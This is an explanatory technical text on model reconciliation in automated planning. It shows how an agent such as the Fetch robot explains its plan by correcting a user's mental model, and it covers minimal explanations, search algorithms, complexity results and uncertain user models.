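# Model Reconciliation: Explaining an Agent's Plan by Correcting the User's Picture of It

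## When an agent's plan needs explaining

In model reconciliation, an automated agent, such as a robot or a scheduling program, explains its plan to the person working with it by correcting that person's beliefs about the task. The agent compares its own description of the task with an estimate of what the user believes, then tells the user the differences that make the plan look wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) set out the idea for automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Later work uses the paper's definitions with small changes.

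### A robot that tucks its arm

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm and a torso that moves up and down. Fetch has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Fetch Robotics tells operators in its *Getting Started* guide to do both whenever they drive the robot, "to avoid potentially unstable operation", and warns in its safety guidelines that the robot can cause significant damage if it falls on a person.

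A user asks Fetch to carry a block from one location to another. Fetch picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives over and puts the block down. To a user who doesn't know about the toppling, the tuck looks pointless, because the robot already had the block and seemingly could have just driven over.

In planning research, a *state* is the set of facts that hold at some moment, such as that the robot is at location 1 and its hand is empty. An *action* has *preconditions* (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), *effects* (facts that it makes true or false) and a *cost*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds, and an *optimal plan* has the lowest possible total cost. The starting state, the goal and the actions make up a *model* of the task. Researchers usually write models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language,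 so that a standard planning program can search them.

In symbols, an agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ only if $pre(a) \subseteq s$. The next state is then $(s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$, where $del(a)$ is the set of facts that the action makes false and $add(a)$ is the set it makes true. The cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, written $C(\pi, M)$, is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan does not reach the goal. $C^*_M$ is the cost of an optimal plan in $M$.

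In the agent's model, moving has three preconditions: the robot is at the place it will leave, its hand is tucked, and it is crouched. Tucking has no preconditions. It tucks the hand and also makes the robot crouch, since the torso comes down so that the arm can rest on the base. The robot can also crouch as a separate action. Fetch's plan has four actions, and no shorter plan works.

In the user's simpler picture, moving requires only that the robot is at its starting point, and tucking does nothing to the torso. Three actions would then be enough (pick up, move, put down), so Fetch's plan would have one too many.

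The user needs only one correction, which is that the robot must tuck its hand before it can move. With that correction, the three-action plan fails at the move, and the shortest plan that still works has four actions, as Fetch's does. The user still doesn't know that the robot must crouch or that tucking lowers the torso, but neither fact is needed to answer the question they asked.

### The model reconciliation problem

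A model reconciliation problem, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, consists of a plan $\pi^*$, the agent's model $M^R$, in which that plan is optimal, and the mental model $M^R_h$, which represents what the user believes about the agent's task and in which the plan may not be optimal. (The $R$ is for robot and the $h$ for human.) An explanation is a set of model updates $\mathcal{E}$. Adding them to the mental model gives an updated one, $\widehat{M}^R_h$, and the explanation succeeds if

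$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}^R_h) = C^*_{\widehat{M}^R_h}.$$

Each update changes one item, such as a precondition of one action, and must agree with the agent's model, so the agent can't justify its plan by making something up.

Under the 2017 definition, any update counted as an explanation if it narrowed the gap between the cost of the agent's plan and the cost of the best plan the user could see. For Fetch, that gap is 1 before the correction and 0 after it. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), a longer journal treatment, made the definition itself stricter by requiring the update to close the gap.

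The two models can differ in any part, including the starting state, the goal and the costs. The same researchers' other running example is a search robot inside a damaged building, with a human commander outside who has only the original blueprint. Rubble has closed some routes and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot's best route runs through a passage that the blueprint shows as blocked. The robot can explain the route by reporting only that this passage is now clear.

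### Why the agent can't just give its own reasons

Programs could explain plans well before 2017. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, describes one well-known technique for answering "why is this action in the plan?". The program traces a chain from the action to the goal. For example, tucking supplies a precondition of moving, moving gets the robot to where it must put the block down, and so on. Everything in the chain comes from the agent's own model.

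The 2017 paper calls this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". It grants that a soliloquy may help an expert debugger who knows how the system works inside, but treats it as hopeless for most other people, whose picture of the task can differ a lot from the agent's.

The older technique would have worked for Fetch, but only by luck, because the chain from tucking to moving happens to contain the fact that the user lacks. Suppose instead that the commander outside the damaged building expects the robot to take a short route through a corridor, but rubble has closed the corridor and the robot takes a longer route. A chain of reasons for the longer route doesn't include the closed corridor, because the robot doesn't go there, so the commander is left thinking that the robot missed the obvious path. To find the missing fact, the agent has to look at the user's model as well as its own.

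This also changes the account of when an explanation is due. In their book on this line of research, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that behaviour can baffle people without being wrong. For example, a toddler who makes the best possible chess move surprises everyone. Behaviour needs explaining when it doesn't match the observer's model of whoever produced it, so the need should shrink as that model improves. The book uses this to explain why long-time collaborators barely need to talk.

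### What the user believes and what the agent thinks the user believes

Three things are easy to confuse here. The agent's model is the description the agent plans with. The user's actual beliefs about the agent's task are in the user's head, where no program can read them. As Sreedharan and colleagues remark in the 2021 article, there is "no PDDL inside the human's head". The mental model is the agent's estimate of the user's beliefs, in a form that a planner can search.

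The book uses separate symbols for the user's beliefs and the agent's estimate of them. Most papers use one symbol for both because, as Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati explain in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, the robot has access only to the estimate. That is reasonable for writing algorithms, but it hides a way that explanations can fail. Suppose a user knows that Fetch must tuck its arm before it moves, but thinks the arm is already tucked. If the agent's estimate leaves out the precondition, the agent will report the precondition, find that its plan is optimal in the updated estimate, and stop. The user will have learned nothing and will still think the tuck is pointless.

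Chakraborti and colleagues discuss a related case, in which the robot is wrong about the human's own model, which covers what the human can do and wants. The robot can't correct for this error because it doesn't know about it. They suggest that when an explanation fails to satisfy the user, the robot should take this as a sign of such an error and look for more information.

The agent's model can be wrong too. The definition doesn't require it to match the world, and an agent can only explain its plan relative to the model it has. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a wheelchair-mounted robot for people with severe motor impairments. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it's closed, and the system overwrites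 its record. When the robot has failed to detect an object, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. The 2017 paper mentions that a user might correct the agent in this way, but its algorithms correct only the user's model.

The basic method only corrects beliefs. Someone can have every fact about the task right and still not see why a plan is good, because the plan is long and there are many alternatives. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues call the remedy for this *inference reconciliation* and distinguish it from model reconciliation. It uses other tools, such as a dialogue about particular steps or a simplified version of the problem. Users often need both kinds of help, and the question "why?" alone doesn't indicate which kind a user needs.

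### "Why this plan?" and "why not that plan?"

A user can put the question in two ways, and the agent owes a different answer to each. "Why not that plan?" names an alternative. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, uses the term *foil* for the alternative that the person has in mind. If the foil is $\hat{\pi}$, the agent has to find updates after which its own plan reaches the goal in the mental model and is cheaper there than the foil:

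$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}^R_h) < C(\hat{\pi}, \widehat{M}^R_h).$$

A user who asks "Why this plan?" names no alternative, so the agent has to treat every other plan as a possible foil. The optimality condition follows from this, because if the plan is optimal in the updated mental model, the user can't think of a better one. A user can also narrow the foils without specifying a single plan. If the user asks "Why did you tuck at all?", the foils are all the plans that leave out the tuck.

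The 2021 article concentrates on "why this plan?", arguing that an answer to it also covers any particular foil. This is nearly right, but optimality guarantees only that the agent's plan is at least as good as the foil, so the two can tie. Suppose the user asks why Fetch didn't tuck first and pick up the block afterwards. As far as the published action definitions show, that plan also works and also costs 4. Both plans contain the same actions, so no correction will give Fetch's plan the lower cost, and the answer is that either would do.

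Answering the broader question means ruling out every alternative, so the agent may have to tell the user things that have no bearing on the one or two plans the user was considering. The explanation can be shorter if the user names a foil, though the user may then name another.

### Three properties from social science

Miller's review lists four findings about how people explain things to each other. The planning literature took up three: explanations are contrastive, selected and social. (The fourth is that citing probabilities persuades people less than citing causes.)

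Of these properties, model reconciliation best captures the contrastive one. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and according to Miller's follow-up paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), they do so when an event surprises them and they expected something different. A contrastive answer is also less work for both the explainer and the listener. Model reconciliation draws the contrast by comparing the cost of the agent's plan with the cost of one foil or of every foil.

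Model reconciliation matches Miller's account of selection less closely. Miller found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones. In model reconciliation, the agent instead prefers the smallest set of updates that explains the plan. For Fetch, the result looks like what a sensible person would say. But several sets may tie for smallest, and counting updates gives no reason to choose one over another. The 2024 book acknowledges this and calls length a "first approximation" of how complex an explanation is.

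An explanation is social, in Miller's sense, because it transfers knowledge within a conversation or other interaction and depends on what the explainer believes about the other person's beliefs. The mental model directly represents what the agent believes the user believes. The basic framework mostly leaves out the conversation, since the exchange ends once the agent delivers its updates.

In 2021 Sreedharan and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, model reconciliation was the only existing plan explanation method with all three properties. That claim looks too strong, because a summary table in their 2020 survey lists several inference reconciliation methods as having all three.

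### What the basic version assumes

Three assumptions hold the basic version together, and its inventors stated all of them openly.

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the user's mental model so that they could concentrate on generating explanations, though they wrote that a real agent would have to learn it. Besch and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for assistive robots because people would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe. Their system uses a large language model to predict the relevant difference between the user's model and the robot's from the user's question and the robot's own records.

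The mental model uses the agent's terms. Both models are in PDDL, at the same level of detail, and the 2021 article also pairs their actions one to one. If the user doesn't know an action exists, the mental model contains a dummy version of it with preconditions that can't be satisfied. These dummy actions don't help when the user thinks about the task in entirely different concepts.

The user plans perfectly. Given a model, the user can find an optimal plan in it, as the planning program can. A lot hangs on this one, because without it the fact that a plan is optimal in the mental model tells the agent little about whether the user will accept it. The 2021 article suggests a softer test, in which the plan's cost only has to come within some margin $\delta$ of the optimum:

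$$|C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}^R_h) - C^*_{\widehat{M}^R_h}| < \delta.$$

The softer test still requires computing the optimum, which isn't always possible. For example, optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, so no algorithm can solve every case. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites this result and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

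## Choosing which model differences to explain

After an agent finds where the user's mental model differs from its own, it has to decide how many of the differences to explain. Reporting all of them may bury the one fact the user needs among dozens that don't matter. But if the agent reports too few, the plan may make sense at first and then look wrong again when the user learns another fact. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues defined four kinds of explanation that balance these risks differently, and wrote search algorithms for the two that are hard to compute.

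### Models as sets of items

An ordinary planner searches through states of the world, but a program looking for an explanation has to search through models. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore break each model into items, one for every fact in the starting state and the goal, and one for every precondition, effect and cost of every action. A function $\Gamma$ turns a model $M$ into the set of its items, $\Gamma(M)$.

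For Fetch, the robot that tucks its arm before driving, the agent's model contains every item in the mental model and three more:

- T: moving has the precondition that the hand is tucked.
- C: moving has the precondition that the robot is crouched.
- A: tucking has the added effect that the robot is crouched.

The model differences are the items that appear in only one of the two sets:

$$D = \Gamma(M^R) \,\Delta\, \Gamma(M^R_h),$$

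where $\Delta$ is the symmetric difference. Here $D = \{T, C, A\}$. A difference can also go the other way. If a commander thinks a corridor is clear when rubble has closed it, the mental model has an item too many and the agent has to remove it.

Each update is an edit to one item. If it turns the set $s_1$ into $s_2$, then $|s_1 \Delta s_2| = 1$, and the rule that updates must agree with the agent's model becomes

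$$s_2 \setminus s_1 \subseteq \Gamma(M^R) \quad\text{and}\quad (s_1 \setminus s_2) \cap \Gamma(M^R) = \emptyset.$$

In words, the agent may add only what is in its own model and remove only what isn't. (The published condition on removals is $s_1 \setminus s_2 \not\subseteq \Gamma(M^R)$. Read literally, that would forbid every addition, because the empty set is a subset of any set, but the published algorithms do what the words intend.)

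An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is then a subset of $D$, and the order of the edits does not matter. With $n$ differences there are $2^n$ possible explanations, so Fetch has eight and a task with ten differences has 1,024.

Correcting a wrong action cost takes two edits, one to remove the old figure and one to add the new. The basic version counts every edit equally, so this correction counts as twice as much to explain as a missing precondition. The agent could weight edits differently without changing the search.

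### Four requirements

The first requirement is *completeness*, the condition in the problem definition that the agent's plan be optimal in the mental model after the updates. This can seem stricter than necessary when the user expected a worse plan than the agent's, since it might appear enough to show that the better plan works.

An explanation can show that a robot's plan is possible and better than the one the user expected, yet leave the user thinking that a third plan is better still. Suppose a commander outside a damaged building thinks that a door is locked, and expects the robot to go the long way round. The robot goes through the door and then makes a detour, because rubble has closed the corridor behind it. If the robot reports only that the door is open, the commander can see that its route is possible and shorter than the long way round. But the commander doesn't know about the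 rubble and now sees an even shorter route straight down the corridor, so the robot has to report the rubble as well.

*Conciseness* means the explanation has few updates. *Computability* means the agent can find the explanation without too much work. The 2017 paper gives no formula for computability.

*Monotonicity* means that an explanation stays complete whatever further differences the user learns. Writing $M^R_h + \mathcal{E}$ for the mental model after the updates in $\mathcal{E}$, an explanation is monotonic if

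$$C(\pi^*, M^R_h + \mathcal{E}') = C^*_{M^R_h + \mathcal{E}'} \quad\text{for every } \mathcal{E}' \text{ with } \mathcal{E} \subseteq \mathcal{E}' \subseteq D.$$

Every monotonic explanation is also complete, since $\mathcal{E}'$ can be $\mathcal{E}$ itself.

Chakraborti and colleagues compare an explanation that is merely complete to teaching Newtonian physics at school and leaving relativity for university. The comparison also shows a drawback of such explanations, since the university course contradicts some of what the pupils learned. In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of doctors, who tell patients less than they tell other doctors but often need what they said to remain true as treatment continues.

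### Four kinds of explanation

A *plan patch explanation* (PPE) contains all the differences that concern actions in the plan, and no others. If $F^M(\pi)$ is the set of items in $M$ that belong to the actions of plan $\pi$, then

$$\mathcal{E}^{PPE} = F^{M^R}(\pi^*) \,\Delta\, F^{M^R_h}(\pi^*).$$

The agent can construct a PPE without any search, but the PPE may not be complete. If the user also thinks that Fetch can throw a block to its destination, the best plan in the mental model is to pick up the block and throw it. Fetch's plan contains no throw, so the PPE doesn't mention throwing, and the user still wonders why the robot drove. The formula also leaves out the starting state and the goal. In the damaged building, the open and closed passages are facts of the starting state, so a PPE that followed the formula exactly would be empty.

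A *model patch explanation* (MPE) contains every difference:

$$\mathcal{E}^{MPE} = D.$$

Explaining every difference between the two models turns the user's mental model into the agent's model. This explanation is always complete, because the plan is assumed to be optimal in the agent's model, and always monotonic, because the user has nothing left to learn about the task. Its only drawback is its length.

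A *minimally complete explanation* (MCE) is the shortest one that is complete, and a *minimally monotonic explanation* (MME) is the shortest one that is monotonic:

$$\mathcal{E}^{MCE} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E} \subseteq D} |\mathcal{E}| \ \text{ such that } \mathcal{E} \text{ is complete},$$

$$\mathcal{E}^{MME} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E} \subseteq D} |\mathcal{E}| \ \text{ such that } \mathcal{E} \text{ is monotonic}.$$

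A minimally complete explanation (MCE) and a minimally monotonic explanation (MME) always exist, because the model patch explanation (MPE) is both complete and monotonic. An MCE is never longer than an MME, since every MME is also complete. There can be several MCEs or several MMEs of the same minimum length.

Chakraborti and colleagues rated the four kinds like this, with a question mark where the agent has to search:

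| | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | no | yes | no | yes |
| MPE | yes | no | yes | yes |
| MCE | yes | yes | no | ? |
| MME | yes | yes | yes | ? |

The "yes" for the conciseness of PPEs is too favorable. In the Fetch example, the plan includes both tucking and moving, and each of the three differences concerns one of these actions, so the PPE is the same as the MPE.

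### All eight explanations for Fetch

Fetch's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. If every action costs 1, the plan costs 4 in any model where it works. For each set of differences the user could be told, the table shows the best plan the user can then find and whether Fetch's plan is as good.

| The user learns | Best plan in the updated mental model | Fetch's plan there | Complete? | Monotonic? |
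|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 actions: pick up, move, put down | costs 4 | no | no |
| T | 4 actions, with a tuck | costs 4 | yes | no |
| C | 4 actions, with a crouch | fails | no | no |
| A | 3 actions: pick up, move, put down | costs 4 | no | no |
| T and C | 5 actions, with a tuck and a crouch | fails | no | no |
| T and A | 4 actions, with a tuck | costs 4 | yes | yes |
| C and A | 4 actions, with a tuck or a crouch | costs 4 | yes | yes |
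| T, C and A | 4 actions, with a tuck | costs 4 | yes | yes |

T is the only single update that works, so it is the MCE. It isn't monotonic, because adding C, which is also true, makes a good plan look broken (see the row for T and C). Suppose Fetch has explained that it must tuck its hand before moving, and the user later reads in the manual that it must also crouch. The user still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they think Fetch needs a separate crouch, which its plan doesn't include.

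Adding A to the explanation prevents this. T and A together are an MME, and so are C and A. Once the user knows T and A, only C is left to learn, and the plan is still optimal after that. The same goes for C and A, where only T is left.

The 2017 paper, the 2021 article and the book by Sreedharan and colleagues show only the pair C and A. The latter two point out in a caption that the MCE is not a subset of the MME. That is true of C and A, but the pair T and A does contain the MCE. Their general claim that an MCE need not be part of an MME still holds.

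The two pairs are equal in length, but T and A looks like the better choice. A user who knows C and A can see two equally good ways to get Fetch ready to drive, a tuck or a simple crouch, and may well ask why the robot tucks its arm, whereas a user who knows T and A sees that it has to. Also, a robot that has already given T as its explanation can make that explanation monotonic by adding one sentence, but it would need two to get to C and A.

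### Searching from the mental model

With eight candidates, a person can fill in the table by hand. For larger tasks, Chakraborti and colleagues find MCEs with A*, a standard search method. Their search keeps a queue of candidate models and always continues from the most promising one, which is the one with the fewest edits.

1. The search starts with the mental model, with no edits.
2. It takes the model with the fewest edits from the queue and runs a planner to find the cost of an optimal plan in that model.
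3. If the agent's plan reaches the goal at that cost, the edits made so far are an MCE and the search stops.
4. Otherwise it puts in the queue every model that one more edit can produce, except those it has already tested, and goes back to step 2.

The result is as short as possible because the search tests every model with one edit before any model with two, and so on.

For Fetch, the first test fails because the user can see a plan with three actions. The queue now holds three models, each with one of the edits T, C and A. If T comes first, the search ends after two tests. If C and A come first, both fail and the search adds pairs of edits to the queue, but it tests T before the pairs because T is a single edit. The search therefore needs at most four tests.

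Among models with equally many edits, the algorithm prefers one with an edit to an action in the agent's plan or in the plan the user currently expects. Changing an action that is in neither plan doesn't affect either plan's cost, so on its own it can't change which plan has the lower cost. Because this preference only breaks ties, it can save time without making the explanation longer.

Calling the planner takes the most computation, because each test is an optimal planning problem that may be about as hard as the one the agent solved to get its plan.

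### Searching from the agent's model

An MME is harder to find because the agent has to check a whole family of models for each candidate. Chakraborti and colleagues instead ask how many model differences the agent can safely leave unexplained.

Let $D$ be the set of differences between the agent's model and the user's, and let $W$ be the subset that the agent withholds. The explanation $D \setminus W$ is monotonic if the plan stays optimal when the user lacks all of $W$ or any part of it. A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) is $D \setminus W$ for the largest such $W$.

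This search starts from the agent's model, in which the plan is optimal, and reverts differences one at a time towards the user's mental model. If withholding a set of differences makes the plan no longer optimal, then no larger set containing it can safely be withheld, because the user might learn every difference outside the smaller set and end up with the same model in which the plan isn't optimal. The algorithm therefore records each set that fails and skips any set that contains one.

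For Fetch, the agent can withhold T, which leaves the user with C and A, or withhold C, which leaves T and A. Withholding A leaves T and C, which fails, so the rule excludes every larger withheld set that contains A. The only remaining candidate is to withhold both T and C. This also fails, because it leaves only A and the user is back to a plan with three actions. The two MMEs are therefore C with A and T with A. If the algorithm applies the rule before each test, it tests only five of the eight models.

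The search skips three models, including the one with T alone. Fetch's plan is optimal in that model, but the search skips it because a user who knows only T is one fact away from the model that fails.

In four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences each, this search expanded 128, 64, 32 and 32 models out of the possible 1,024.

### An approximate test

Since the planner calls take up most of the time, Chakraborti and colleagues also tried an approximate MCE search, which replaces the optimality test with three cheaper checks:

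- The agent's plan reaches the goal in the updated mental model.
- Either the plan costs less than it did in the original mental model, or the plan that the user expected no longer works.
- Every action in the plan provides at least one fact that a later action or the goal needs, and no action in between undoes it.

An optimal plan has to pass the third check, because if an action provided nothing, the agent could improve the plan by leaving it out. But a plan can pass all three checks without being optimal. In the locked-door example, suppose the robot tells the commander only that the door is open. The robot's route now works, where before it was impossible, and each move takes the robot to where the next one starts. The plan passes all three checks, but the commander still sees the shorter route down the corridor.

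For Fetch, the three checks happen to give the right answer on all eight rows of the table. On larger problems they are sometimes wrong, and the 2017 measurements show roughly how often.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The experiments used four problems from each of three standard test domains for planners: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (planetary exploration) and Logistics (delivering packages). Chakraborti and colleagues made the mental models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model, so no real person's beliefs were involved. The 2021 article reports the same figures.

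| Domain | Differences | PPE size | MCE size | MME size | Seconds for an MCE | Seconds for an MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

Searching for a smaller explanation is most useful in Rover, where the agent could explain its plan with one or two updates out of ten. A plan patch explanation (PPE) would have listed nine or ten. In Logistics, searching could leave out little because nearly every difference mattered to the plan.

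Chakraborti and colleagues give the rule of thumb that an MCE is shorter than an MME, which is far shorter than an MPE. Their figures support it only in BlocksWorld. In all eight Rover and Logistics problems, the MCE and the MME were the same size, so ensuring that the user's later discoveries couldn't invalidate the explanation didn't make it longer. In Rover, though, the agent took about twenty times as long to find the MME as the MCE on three problems, and almost 300 times as long on the fourth.

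Logistics shows the opposite pattern, with MMEs faster to find than MCEs. This is because the MME search starts from the agent's model, while the MCE search starts from the mental model. When almost every difference matters, the MME search fails at nearly every first step and soon has nothing left to try, but the MCE search has to try all the smaller sets of differences first.

The approximate test saved little time. In BlocksWorld and Rover it took about as long as the exact search and found explanations of the same size. It was much faster only on two Logistics problems, at 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100, because it stopped at an incomplete explanation with three updates when the shortest complete one had five.

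In a separate test on BlocksWorld, the exact MCE search took 2.2 to 18.5 seconds with 3 differences and 48 to 6,850 seconds with 10. On one problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with 3 differences to 109 with 5, 600 with 7 and almost two hours with 10. This test used different mental models from those behind the table, where ten differences in the same domain took about two minutes at most. The number of differences alone is therefore a poor predictor of search time. Search time also depends heavily on the length of the shortest explanation, because the search tests every smaller set first. With ten differences, the search finds an MCE of two updates within 56 tests, but can take 638 to find one of five.

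These times come from 2017 hardware and a 2017 planner. A current machine would be faster, but each extra difference would still double the number of possible models.

### How hard the problem is

The question marks in the 2017 ratings remained unresolved for some years. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) noted that researchers still agreed little on how hard it is to find minimal explanations, and proved that a yes-or-no version of the problem is $\Sigma^p_2$-complete.

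A problem is in the class NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution. In $\Sigma^p_2$, checking a solution can itself be a hard problem. Finding explanations belongs there, at least when every action has cost 1, because it asks whether there is a small set of updates under which no plan shorter than the agent's works. Someone who guesses the right updates still has to rule out every shorter plan. Each of those plans is easy to check, because it has fewer actions than the plan the agent already has. This makes the problem easier in the worst case than planning from scratch, where the shortest plan may be too long to write down. It is still probably too hard for any method to solve quickly on every input.

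Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, use this two-part form. They observe that most methods still search blindly, trying the smallest sets first, and call the existing heuristics rudimentary at best. They first propose translating the problem into Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts and a follower responds. The leader picks the updates, and the follower checks whether they explain the plan. They also translate the problem into FOND planning, in which an action can have more than one outcome. Both translations let the agent use solvers that other researchers have already built and tuned.

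### Explanations from logic

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) presents an earlier, logic-based way to speed up the search. It represents the agent's and the user's knowledge as two sets of logical statements. Given a conclusion $\varphi$ that follows from the agent's statements but not from the user's, the task is to find the fewest statements the agent can pass on so that $\varphi$ follows from the user's statements too.

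For a plan with $n$ actions, the conclusion is that nobody can reach the goal sooner:

$$\varphi = \bigwedge_{t=0}^{n-1} \neg g_t,$$

where $g_t$ means that the goal holds at step $t$. A separate check makes sure that the plan itself works. The formula counts steps, so it assumes that all actions cost the same.

After a failed test, the A* search moves to the next model with almost no new information, while the logical method uses the failure to choose its next candidate. When a set of statements is insufficient, a solver computes a *correction set*, a group of the agent's statements of which the user needs at least one. The next candidate is the smallest *hitting set*, a set containing at least one statement from every correction set found so far. The first candidate to pass must be the smallest possible, because any sufficient set also has to contain a statement from every correction set.

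In the paper's worked example, with the letters changed, the agent knows five things: p or q is true, q implies r, q implies s, r is false, and s is false. So q is false and p is true. The user knows that r is false, plus something irrelevant, and can't conclude p.

1. With nothing added, p doesn't follow. The solver finds that the user needs "q implies r" or "q implies s".
2. The method tries "q implies r". The user can now rule out q but still doesn't know that one of p and q is true. The solver finds that they need "p or q".
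3. The method tries both statements together, and p follows.

It needed three tests, although the agent has four statements that the user lacks and so sixteen sets to choose from.

Vasileiou and colleagues compared their program with the 2017 one on the same laptop, using twelve problems from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. When the user's model was missing just one precondition or one effect per action, the two programs were about equally fast on most problems. When it was missing several of both per action, the 2017 program solved none of the twelve problems within its 25-minute limit, while the new one solved each in 0.2 to 137 seconds. On one Logistics problem in which the user knew no preconditions, the new program took 0.2 seconds and the 2017 one took 271. But the new program was slower on one BlocksWorld problem, taking 125 seconds to the 2017 program's 9.5.

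The two programs produce slightly different kinds of explanation. The 2017 search edits general descriptions of actions, such as "moving requires a tucked hand". The logical method works with facts about particular steps, so it can explain why something was true at step 3. But someone has to turn its output into a statement that a user would recognise. It also first deletes any of the user's statements that conflict with the agent's and then minimises only what it adds, so it doesn't count the false beliefs the user has to give up.

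The method is not specific to planning, so Vasileiou and colleagues also tried it on large logic puzzles from solver competitions. In one case it found a 708-statement explanation in 92 seconds, which is impressive computationally, but the explanation is too long for people to read in practice. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends the logical approach to uncertain knowledge.

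### When there is no plan to explain

All of these methods rely on the optimality test. Mir Md Sajid Sarwar questions this test in his thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, and takes up the question of why no plan exists at all, which doesn't involve optimality.

His main example is a warehouse robot that has to carry a box across a grid of cells. Its battery starts with 10 units and loses 2 in an ordinary cell and 4 in a cell that is slippery with oil. The robot can recharge at one cell. No route of the permitted length works, but the user, who doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles, thinks the robot can do the job.

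The method goes through the routes that the user might suggest, and deals with each in up to three steps.

1. It ignores the battery and checks whether the route exists on the robot's map. If an obstacle blocks it, the method reports the first connection that is missing and deletes it from the user's map, so that no later route can use it.
2. If the route exists, the method checks whether the battery would last according to the user's own beliefs. If not, it drops the route, since the user and the robot agree that it fails.
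3. If the user would expect the route to work, the method looks in the agent's model for the smallest group of constraints that can't all hold at once, and traces it back to a stretch of the route. In the example, the stretch runs through two oily cells, where the battery gives out just before the charging station.

From then on the method can skip every route that contains the same stretch.

This is closer to the optimality test than it looks. A plan is optimal if no lower-cost plan exists, which is what Vasileiou and colleagues' formula expresses, while Sarwar's user has to accept that no plan exists at any cost. Feasibility is the right test for that question, but it can't replace optimality when the user asks "why this plan?", because a user who can see a lower-cost plan will keep asking about it.

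In Sarwar's tests, the agent produced explanations much faster when the user named a foil. Explaining why one particular route fails took 0.6 seconds or less on average in every test, while ruling out every route of up to 15 cells took between 11 minutes and more than three and a half hours. In the longest run, the method went through 98,862 routes, and the full explanation contained 3 missing connections and 41,513 stretches of route on which the robot would fail. The method does not look for a smallest set, as an MCE search would, so a user who wants an answer they can take in would do better to ask about one route at a time.

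## Explaining when the user's beliefs are uncertain

The search methods for minimal explanations start from an exact mental model, which an agent rarely has. The agent may not know what the user believes, such as whether the user thinks that Fetch must crouch before it moves. Or the user may be unsure, and think it only fairly likely that Fetch must crouch. The agent can resolve its own uncertainty by asking, but if the user is unsure, asking only confirms that.

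Work on the agent's uncertainty came first. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (2018) replaced the single mental model with a set of candidates. Their 2021 journal article keeps the definitions and adds experiments.

### Many possible mental models

An *annotated model* is a planning model in which the agent marks some items as merely possible. Actions can have possible preconditions and effects alongside the known ones, and the starting state and goal can have possible facts. Each possible item $f$ has a probability $p(f)$, the agent's confidence that $f$ is in the user's real model.

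If there are $k$ possible items, each can be present or absent, so there are $2^k$ candidate mental models. The likelihood of a candidate $M_i$ is

$$L(M_i) = \prod_{f \text{ in } M_i} p(f) \times \prod_{f \text{ not in } M_i} (1 - p(f)),$$

where $f$ ranges over the possible items.

An agent could learn such a model from plans the user has made or accepted, or by estimating how the user's beliefs have drifted since the two last agreed. Even if the agent knows only the names of the actions the user has in mind, it can mark every fact as a possible precondition and effect of every action. Sreedharan and colleagues mention this option but consider it more efficient to learn from data first.

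### How likely an explanation is to work

The *robustness* of an explanation is the total likelihood of the candidates in which it works:

$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{i \,:\, \pi^* \text{ is optimal in } M_i + \mathcal{E}} L(M_i).$$

As before, in the Fetch example, T is the fact that moving requires a tucked hand, C is the fact that moving requires a crouch, and A is the fact that tucking also makes the robot crouch. Suppose the agent is sure that the user doesn't know A, but thinks there is a 0.8 chance that they know T and a 0.5 chance that they know C. There are then four candidates: the user knows both T and C (probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), only T (0.4), only C (0.1), or neither (0.1).

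| The agent explains | Knows neither (0.1) | Knows only T (0.4) | Knows only C (0.1) | Knows both (0.4) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | fails | works | fails | fails | 0.4 |
| T | works | works | fails | fails | 0.5 |
| C | fails | fails | fails | fails | 0 |
| A | fails | works | works | works | 0.9 |
| T and A | works | works | works | works | 1 |
| C and A | works | works | works | works | 1 |

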